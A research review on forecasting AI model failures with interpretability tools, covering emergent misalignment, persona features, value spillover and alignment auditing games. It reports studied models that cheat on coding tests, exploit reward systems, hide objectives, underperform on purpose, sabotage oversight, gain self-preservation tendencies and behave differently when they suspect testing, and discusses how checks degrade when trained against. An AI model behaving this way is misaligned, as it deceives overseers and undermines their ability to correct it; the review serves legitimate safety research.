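where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and λ sets the penalty for using many features. Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions can rebuild the activations with strengths of 3 and 4, and the third can do it alone with a strength of 5. The penalty is 7λ in the first case and 5λ in the second, so the autoencoder prefers the single feature. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most and give it a name.

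In one early test on a layer of 512 neurons, a sparse autoencoder found more than 4,000 features. A person who didn't know which were which rated the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists faults in sparse autoencoders: features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change with the random seed.

Researchers turned to these methods partly because individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for only 35% of the neurons in a standard language model. Changing the network's design raised this to 60%, though it may have made other features harder to find.

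### Simple probes did better on shifted data

If human-recognizable features generalize better, a classifier built from a few of them should stay accurate when the data change. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks by comparing linear probes, which can use all of a layer's activations, with probes limited to a few autoencoder features.

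Eight of the tasks also had shifted test data, which, for example, changed the language of the text or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The ordinary probes did better overall on this data. The autoencoder probes gave no consistent advantage in the other difficult conditions either, such as when training examples were scarce or some labels were wrong.

The team then tested whether irrelevant features were the cause. For three of the shifted tasks, a language model ranked eight features by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC by 0.052 on one task and 0.024 on another, but the third task seemed to need all eight. Deleting concepts that looked wrong also had mixed results in the bottlenecks that Enouen and Galhotra edited.

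In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than linear probes on data that differed from the training data, and the team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders partly for this reason.

In the discussion that followed, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks said he thought the result was evidence against the more general hypothesis that classifiers generalize better if they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He argued that it did not show a fault in sparse autoencoders, since even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better classifiers. Neel Nanda, of the Google DeepMind team, replied that the size of the gap suggested the autoencoder had failed to find the right concept, or that "harmful intent" was not a real concept for the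 model.

Both explanations fit the data. Marks also noted that the probes' features were selected automatically, and said that a fairer test would let people use their understanding to select or exclude features. Such a test would be closer to how an expert would use a concept list. The three tasks in which a language model ranked the features are only a small version of it.

### A feature that rises before the tests fail

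These experiments used a model's activations to classify text. Forecasting a model's own behaviour is a different task, and emergent misalignment has become the main test case. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

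The team ran a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o before and after this training and looked for features that had become more active. They narrowed 2.1 million features to 1,000 candidates and steered the model with each. Of the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment, the top one was active on speech by morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others involved sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better.

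The rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the study's training subjects, but the team had chosen the feature partly because it rose in misaligned models. They report that a single misaligned model would have been enough to find the most relevant features, which makes this choice less of a concern.

The evidence for early warning comes from training on mixtures of good and bad examples. In the team's tests, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice examples were bad, or when 75% of the code examples were insecure. The toxic persona feature had already risen substantially when 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

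However, the misalignment appeared in separate models trained on more bad data, and the models trained on 5% bad data did not become misaligned later. The rise at 5% may reflect a real tendency that 44 test questions were too few to reveal, or it may be a false alarm. Measuring the feature could still help a developer identify a dataset that would be dangerous if the share of bad examples grew.

A model that the team trained to cheat on coding tasks gives better evidence that the feature could reveal unknown problems. It also scored zero on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active. Other tests showed that this model was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, which is a different kind of misbehaviour from the one the feature was chosen for.

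The toxic persona feature is a concept that people can recognise, though the team named it only after finding it. They measured its rise after training. Such a measurement could come before anyone notices bad behaviour, but here the team already knew what misbehaviour to look for. They also ranked features by how much each rose on the training data, without using the misalignment questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100, but an auditor who didn't already know which features mattered would still have had to pick them out.

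In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features, including ones for deception and manipulation, in four open-weight models. Steering with single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases. This supports the claim that such features affect behaviour, but doesn't measure how well they forecast it.

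Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, start from a named trait instead. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that researchers extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and used them to predict and control personality changes caused by narrow training. The paper explains emergent misalignment by arguing that moving along an existing "evil" direction lowers the training loss more efficiently than learning only to write insecure code. If so, the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one, much as a metal token on a chest X-ray may be an easier cue than a cloudy lung.

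### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) question the persona explanation. (They are not the Li and colleagues who trained the bracket models.) They asked whether they could predict, without identifying any concept of evil, which prompts would produce bad answers.

Their predictor is the distance between a new prompt and the training data inside the original model, before the harmful training. If h(x) is the activation at the last token of prompt x and μ is the average activation for the training prompts, the distance is

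1 − cos(h(x), μ).

The experiment covered 12 combinations of six language models and four harmful training datasets. The test set contained 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Another language model scored each trained model's answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the worse the answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. (A rank correlation compares the order of two sets of values instead of their sizes.) Before the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07.

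The team calculated the −0.73 correlation from group averages, after sorting the prompts by distance and dividing them into groups of up to 20. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual prompts. If the relationship is roughly linear and the remaining variation is random, a correlation of about −0.23 across single prompts would produce −0.73 across averages of 20. The distance is therefore better at identifying risky kinds of prompt than at predicting the answer to a particular prompt.

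The team also reported the layer with the best correlation, which they could identify only after training. Many other layers showed the same pattern, so this choice probably does not explain the result. The measure needs only the original model and the training prompts, so a developer could compute it before training.

But a developer can't use the distance to judge whether a dataset is harmful, because the calculation uses the training prompts but not the answers. Good medical answers to the same questions would give the same distances, although training on them should not make the model misaligned. The measure can predict where misbehaviour will appear only if the developer already knows that the training will cause it.

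For three of the four datasets, the distance is also confounded with how open-ended a prompt is. These datasets consist of advice, and open-ended prompts tended to be closer to them and also leave more room for a harmful answer. Li and colleagues did not find this problem with insecure code. The outcome is also uncertain because the language model's evilness scores correlated at only 0.60 with human scores on a sample of 200 answers.

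The distance stopped predicting how evil the answers were when the team changed the wording of the questions but not their meaning. After the team paraphrased questions or added random tokens to the end, the correlations were between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction fitted to the original activations did better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. However, fitting it required evilness scores from the misaligned model, so it can't forecast behaviour before training.

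Other results in the study suggest there may be no single "misalignment" direction to monitor. In one language model, the directions for misalignment from training on medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice model's own misalignment direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%. An auditor who learned to recognise misalignment from one of these two datasets could have misjudged a model trained on the other.

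This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that their toxic persona feature worked for both insecure code and bad advice. The two teams used different models and methods for finding directions, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment isn't a general evil persona, because models told to act evil did not, on average, behave worse on prompts closer to the training data. The correlation averaged −0.08 across four models but ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. This argument is weaker than the evidence about directions. Training could strengthen a persona that becomes active mainly on prompts like those in the training data, and then both explanations would be partly right.

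### Forecasting the effect of training on 66 values

Emergent misalignment is one example of how training a model on one behaviour can change others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast such changes for 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models. Most were desirable, such as giving honest feedback on creative work or respecting a user's choices.

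They trained copies of four base models on one value at a time. One training method used pairs of better and worse answers, and the other used examples of good answers. To see how each copy had changed, they used 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. If a is how often a model follows a value before training and a′ is how often it does afterwards, the effect is

- (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the value becomes stronger, and
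- (a′ − a) / a if it becomes weaker.

For example, if a model follows a value 60% of the time and training on another value raises this to 80%, the effect is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If training lowers it to 30%, the effect is −0.3/0.6 = −0.5.

The team then represented each value in five ways and checked whether training on one value had more effect on values with similar representations. The simplest representation was the value's written description. The other four were example answers, changes in the model's weights, persona vectors, and the direction in which training would push the activations.

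Similarity between written descriptions of traits had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with how much training on one trait affected another. The best methods based on activations, including persona vectors, reached 0.45. No method that gives the same similarity in both directions could score above about 0.89, because training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty.

This is better evidence of forecasting than the persona feature study provides, because the team computed the vectors from the base models before training on the values and chose the layer without using the results they were trying to predict. The concepts have names that people understand, but the names and descriptions alone predicted almost nothing. The useful information was in how the model responded when it applied a value. A language model may connect two values that a person would consider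 unrelated.

A correlation of 0.45 still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. A much better predictor in the team's data is the result of the same training on a different model. The effects on two models had correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 when the type of training was the same, and 0.58 to 0.69 when it differed. A developer who could train a small model first would learn more from watching it than from comparing persona vectors in the large one. Liu and colleagues don't report whether the vectors would improve that forecast.

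Persona vectors also helped predict how robustly a model would follow several values at once. The team trained versions of one model on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted into the conversation an answer that went against the chosen values and checked whether the model returned to them. Models were more likely to return if the values in their set had similar persona vectors, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similarity between the values' written descriptions was 0.12 and not statistically significant.

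The study leaves out the behaviours an early warning system would most need to predict. The team dropped values related to extreme risks because models refused to write the bad examples the method required.

### Which forecasts worked best?

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* compares a wider range of forecasts, including some that rely directly on human concepts. It covers 24 traits, including power-seeking, honesty, cooperation and self-preservation, in three language models. The team strengthened one trait at a time and measured the "spillover" onto the others. To strengthen a trait, they used an instruction, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning. The analysis excludes 24 of the 240 runs because they failed to change the intended trait.

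The table shows the rank correlation between each forecast and the spillover from fine-tuning.

| Forecast | What it requires | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other two models | Results from other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | Results from the same model, without training | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning on the other traits | Other training runs on the same model | 0.58 |
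| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | Another training run on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with its best instructions | A description of the experiment and the tests | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | A few neutral training runs | 0.34 |
| Human psychology | Known correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | A description of the traits or sample training data | 0.24 |
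| Effect in the opposite direction, from B to A | Other training runs on the same model | 0.18 |

As in the study of 66 values, the best predictor of one model's behaviour was the behaviour of another model with the same training. The easiest good forecast came from telling a model to seek power and seeing what else changed, which gave a fair idea of what fine-tuning it to seek power would do. Neither forecast requires examining the model's internals.

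Claude could read the tests but not the results when it made its own forecasts and those based on human psychology. For the psychology forecast, it matched the models' traits to human ones and predicted spillover from how strongly those traits go together in people. This is probably the closest any of these studies comes to using an expert's list of concepts, although Claude made the predictions rather than a psychologist.

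The psychology forecast did fairly well for some traits, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.71 for spillover onto narcissism, power-seeking, claims of superintelligence and compliance with harmful requests. It was badly wrong about cooperation. People who cooperate tend to be agreeable, but fine-tuning models to cooperate made them less agreeable and less caring towards users. It also raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations on a log-odds scale, although a developer relying on the everyday meaning of "cooperation" would have expected a safer model.

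Much of the spillover depended little on which trait was trained. The average effect of training on other traits predicted it as well as an instruction did. In one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, these average changes had a correlation of 0.88 with the differences between the model and its base version. This suggests that almost any fine-tuning partly undid the model's earlier training as an assistant. A forecast can therefore score well by identifying the traits that change easily, even if it contains no information about how one trait affects another. Some traits changing easily under any training could also explain some of the agreement between the models that Liu and colleagues trained.

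The team also looked for the behavioural patterns inside a model, using an earlier version of the data. They fine-tuned 24 copies of one base model, each on a different trait, and measured the average change in activations on neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of copies had changed in broadly similar directions, even when the traits were opposites. A shared shift accounted for about half the length of each change. After the team removed it, opposite traits were no further apart than random pairs. Of the six groups of traits found in behaviour, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance. This suggests that measuring how a model's activations have moved after training may reveal little about which traits have changed. The result doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.45, because these changes are different from persona vectors, which come from contrasting a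 trait with its opposite.

Training on harmless traits raised self-preservation more often than it raised any other concerning trait, so self-preservation would be especially important to forecast. For example, fine-tuning models to claim they were sentient raised it by 1.10 standard deviations. The psychology forecast had a correlation of −0.14 with spillover onto self-preservation, slightly worse than no forecast.

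## How reliable would such an early warning be?

A rank correlation is not enough for a developer to decide whether to release a particular model. A useful warning has to come before release, flag most of the models that will fail and pass most of the sound ones. It also has to work for faults that nobody thought to look for. Ong Ly and colleagues' scrambling method can be used before release and needs no list of suspected cues, but eleven comparisons are too few to estimate its hit rate or false alarm rate.

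### What a flag is worth

If failures are rare, even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models will fail, and a test flags 90% of those 20 and 10% of the sound models. It flags 18 failing models and 98 sound ones, so only about 16% of its 116 flags are right. If 300 of the 1,000 will fail, the same test flags 270 failing models and 70 sound ones, and about 79% of its flags are right. With a hit rate h, a false alarm rate f and a share b of models that will fail, the share of flags that are right is

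hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

Nobody knows b for serious misalignment, but it is probably much lower than the share of medical imaging models that lose accuracy at a new hospital.

A flag that is right 16% of the time can still help auditors decide which models to examine. If they can examine only 50 of the 1,000 models, 50 chosen at random will include one failing model on average, while 50 chosen from the flagged models will include about eight.

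A flag can also trigger a second test. If that test has the same error rates, it will flag about 16 of the 18 failing models that the first test caught and 10 of the 98 sound ones it flagged by mistake, and 62% of those second flags will be right. The two tests together miss about 4 of the 20 failing models. These figures assume the tests make unrelated errors. Two tests that both respond to sarcasm, for example, might flag the same sound models.

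The test has to be more reliable to justify blocking a model's release. If 2% of models will fail, blocking every flagged model holds back more than five sound models for each failing one. That makes sense only if releasing a failing model does over five times as much harm as holding back a sound one, which may well be true of a model that could sabotage its developer but is less often true of one that grades knee X-rays. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1.8%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, someone would have to run the test on about 165 sound models and get no false alarms.

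### Cues that nobody suspected

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user does not already suspect. They trained models to classify hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For example, they put a hospital tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding the cue to images from other classes switched the model's prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time.

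Saliency maps and TCAV could both reveal the tag and the stripes to a user who knew what to look for, but they did poorly on the blur. An auditor who suspects nothing may look only at ordinary images and test only clinical concepts. The TCAV scores for those concepts did not differ significantly between models that relied on the tag and models that did not, so an auditor who only compared the models with experts' concepts would have passed both kinds of model.

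Saliency maps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On the dog photographs, maps from the simplest method scored 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that ignored it. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that machine learning explanations reflect how much a feature stands out rather than how much it helps with the task, which would explain this result.

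The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog breed classifier. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, people who saw saliency maps or TCAV scores gave the sound model a median of 4 and the faulty one a median of 3. People who saw only predictions gave both models a median of 4. The explanations seem to have made people more doubtful of the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. Among people who got a warning, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model, giving it a median of 2.

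*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a direct reply, argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a way to compare different types of explanation. In a large experiment reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), explanations helped people in two of three scenarios, including bias detection. They did not help when the important parts of the image looked alike across classes, because a map shows which parts of an image influence the model but not which features it uses there.

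Newer methods search for the cue automatically. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent that guesses what an image model relies on, generates pictures with and without that property, and revises its guess if the model's scores do not fit. Without being given a list of suspected cues, the agent found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, uses crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

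Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*, did something similar for sound. They trained one classifier on clips in which applause always came with laughter, and four others on similar pairs. For each classifier, they picked out the moments that most affected its answers, had six audio models describe them, and kept any concept that at least three models agreed on. Four of the five classifiers had learned the shortcut. The method correctly named three of these shortcuts (laughter, male speech and speaking), but for the fourth it reported "continuous sound" instead of wind.

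The fifth classifier was trained on clocks alongside dogs but had not learned to use the clocks, and the method did not report them. This is only one good test for false alarms. The method also reported a "beep" and an "explosion" for a classifier trained on applause without laughter. Bolaños and colleagues could trace the "beep" to music that had been cut short and the "explosion" to applause mistaken for one, but an auditor would have had to investigate both.

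Cues that are rare or invisible to experts are even harder to detect. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that combining the maps from many images can reveal shortcuts that appear in only a small fraction of them. But *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. Experts could not list such a cue, and a method that describes cues in words might also miss it.

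### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditing games test whether people or programs can find a fault that someone else has planted in a language model. In the best-known game, Marks and colleagues (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025) gave four teams a model whose hidden objective was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. The teams' methods included talking to the model and using sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious features inside it. In another game that *AuditBench* cites, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were underperforming on purpose.

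Later the same year, Anthropic gave the game to an automated auditing agent. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time and often lost because it fixed on an early guess. Combining the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. The most useful tools were those for examining the model's internals and a search engine for its training data. However, Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the results may be too favourable.

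Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and had learned not to admit it. An automated auditor could make ten guesses about each model.

| Test | Faults found | Sound models included |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | None |
| Anthropic, automated auditors | 13% of runs alone, 42% combined | None |
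| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 35.5% of runs | None |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best extra tool | 58.0% of runs | None |
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with an automated auditor | 3 of 3 saboteurs | 2, neither flagged |
| Treutlein and colleagues, automated auditor alone | 1 of 3 saboteurs | 2 |

The best tool in AuditBench used another language model to produce many varied prompts, without looking inside the model being audited. Tools that did look inside raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made little difference or lowered it on the others. They sometimes helped a lot. In one set of runs, the auditor found a model's hostility to AI regulation once in 16 attempts by chatting alone, and eight times when it could also see sparse autoencoder features. With another model, which cheated on coding tests, the features pointed directly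 to programming problems, but the auditor asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating.

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so its results give hit rates but no false alarm rates. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work openly and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to review the results. The researcher identified all five correctly. The auditor's own summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence in single conversations was lost among thousands of others.

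Five models are too few to establish error rates. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 78% of sound models would still pass both 5% of the time. The audit also relied on the models' behaviour, so it provides little evidence about their internal concepts.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. The models showed each quirk about equally often, but the training method greatly affected how easily tools that examine a model's internals could detect it. Quirks were often harder to detect when the team mixed them into a model's ordinary training, as might happen in real development,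 than when it added them afterwards.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a more successful internal audit, which identified three objectives planted in two models, including promoting an invented dessert. The features it found were 5 to 22 times as active when the model displayed the objective as in matched controls, and suppressing them removed the behaviour. That is strong evidence that the models used those features. But the team had added each objective separately and had prompts that brought it out, and an auditor of a new model would not have such prompts.

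*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested internal tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma said that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9 when it returned 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The team collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. None of three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders, improved its predictions.

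The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but one tool's outputs linked them causally in only 0.6% of the cases where a causal link existed. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk is easier to spot than a natural mistake because it introduces ideas unrelated to the conversation. The cause of a natural mistake is already in the prompt, so finding it inside the model is not suspicious.

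Defenders of such tools often reply that the tools are meant to suggest explanations, which other tests can then check. Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each of four published examples from a description of the behaviour alone. The AI regulation case in AuditBench supports the defenders, because the features suggested a line of questioning that the auditor rarely found without help. The comparison also excluded tools that change a model's activations, such as the swaps that Huang and colleagues used to predict wrong answers, because those come close to running the experiment.

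### Training a model to pass the check

If a developer uses a warning signal as a training target, the signal may improve without the model becoming safer. Concept bottlenecks, for example, are trained directly for concept accuracy. The best of them matched almost all the bird labels but missed most of the altered attributes in Bader and colleagues' images.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested the problem more directly. They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch, a background that went with the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. They then trained networks to minimise

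L_task + λ L_explanation,

where the second term penalises explanations that disagree with a human outline of the clothing. This raised the share of the explanation that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy after the shortcut stopped working rose by at most 1.6 points.

Suppose a hospital accepts only models whose explanations place at least 70% of their weight on the relevant anatomy. Training of this kind could raise a model's share from 60% to 74%, enough to pass, while barely changing how the model performs when a shortcut fails.

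Dembinsky and colleagues found a partial remedy in using the outlines to change the training images instead of the explanations. Training the network on extra images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. It worked best for patches and backgrounds, which the outline removes, and less well for the tint, which also covers the clothing. The team chose how strongly to apply each method based on accuracy on the shifted test images, so all these gains are probably close to the best case.

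Developers can also keep one measure out of training and use it only for checking. If a developer instead trained a language model to keep Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature low, a low value would no longer be independent evidence of good behaviour. Even without direct training, repeatedly choosing whichever model scores best on a check would gradually make the check less reliable.

### False confidence in familiar concepts

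People may trust a model more because its concepts look familiar. Adebayo and colleagues warn of "illusory confidence" from one of their methods, which lists the training images that most influenced an answer. When a model relied on the hospital tag, more of the top images for a tagged X-ray were also tagged. Since only one class had tags, those images came from the right class, which could reassure a user who did not notice the tags.

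A familiar label can also be wrong in a way that ordinary data can't reveal. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data include only male doctors. A neuron that is active for "doctor" and leads to a masculine translation could represent the person's profession or sex. Labelling it "male" would make the model look unbiased, but testing that label would require sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs.

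A model's own explanations have a similar problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak language models predict what the trained models would do, but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability research.

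The best reply is to judge an explanation by what it predicts. The agent that found CLIP's reliance on classrooms had to predict which new pictures would get high scores, and it kept searching if its predictions were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues could check an explanation of a language model's behaviour by editing the prompt, and a full investigation cost only $1–2. An explanation that passes such tests deserves more trust than one that merely sounds expert.

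### Models that suspect a test

Behavioural tests have their own weakness because a model may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. One saboteur in Treutlein and colleagues' audit wondered in its written reasoning whether a request was real. The team did not train any saboteurs to recognise tests, which they name as a limitation.

Outputs from newer models more often mention that the model may be being tested. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model had identified it as a test, so a reliable internal signal would be more useful.

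Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic already uses internal tools to look for suspicion that a model does not put into words, as in its reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic mostly presents these readings with caution, and nobody can check them against a known answer. Karvonen and colleagues therefore regard the tools' failure on questions with known answers as a bad sign for harder cases like these.
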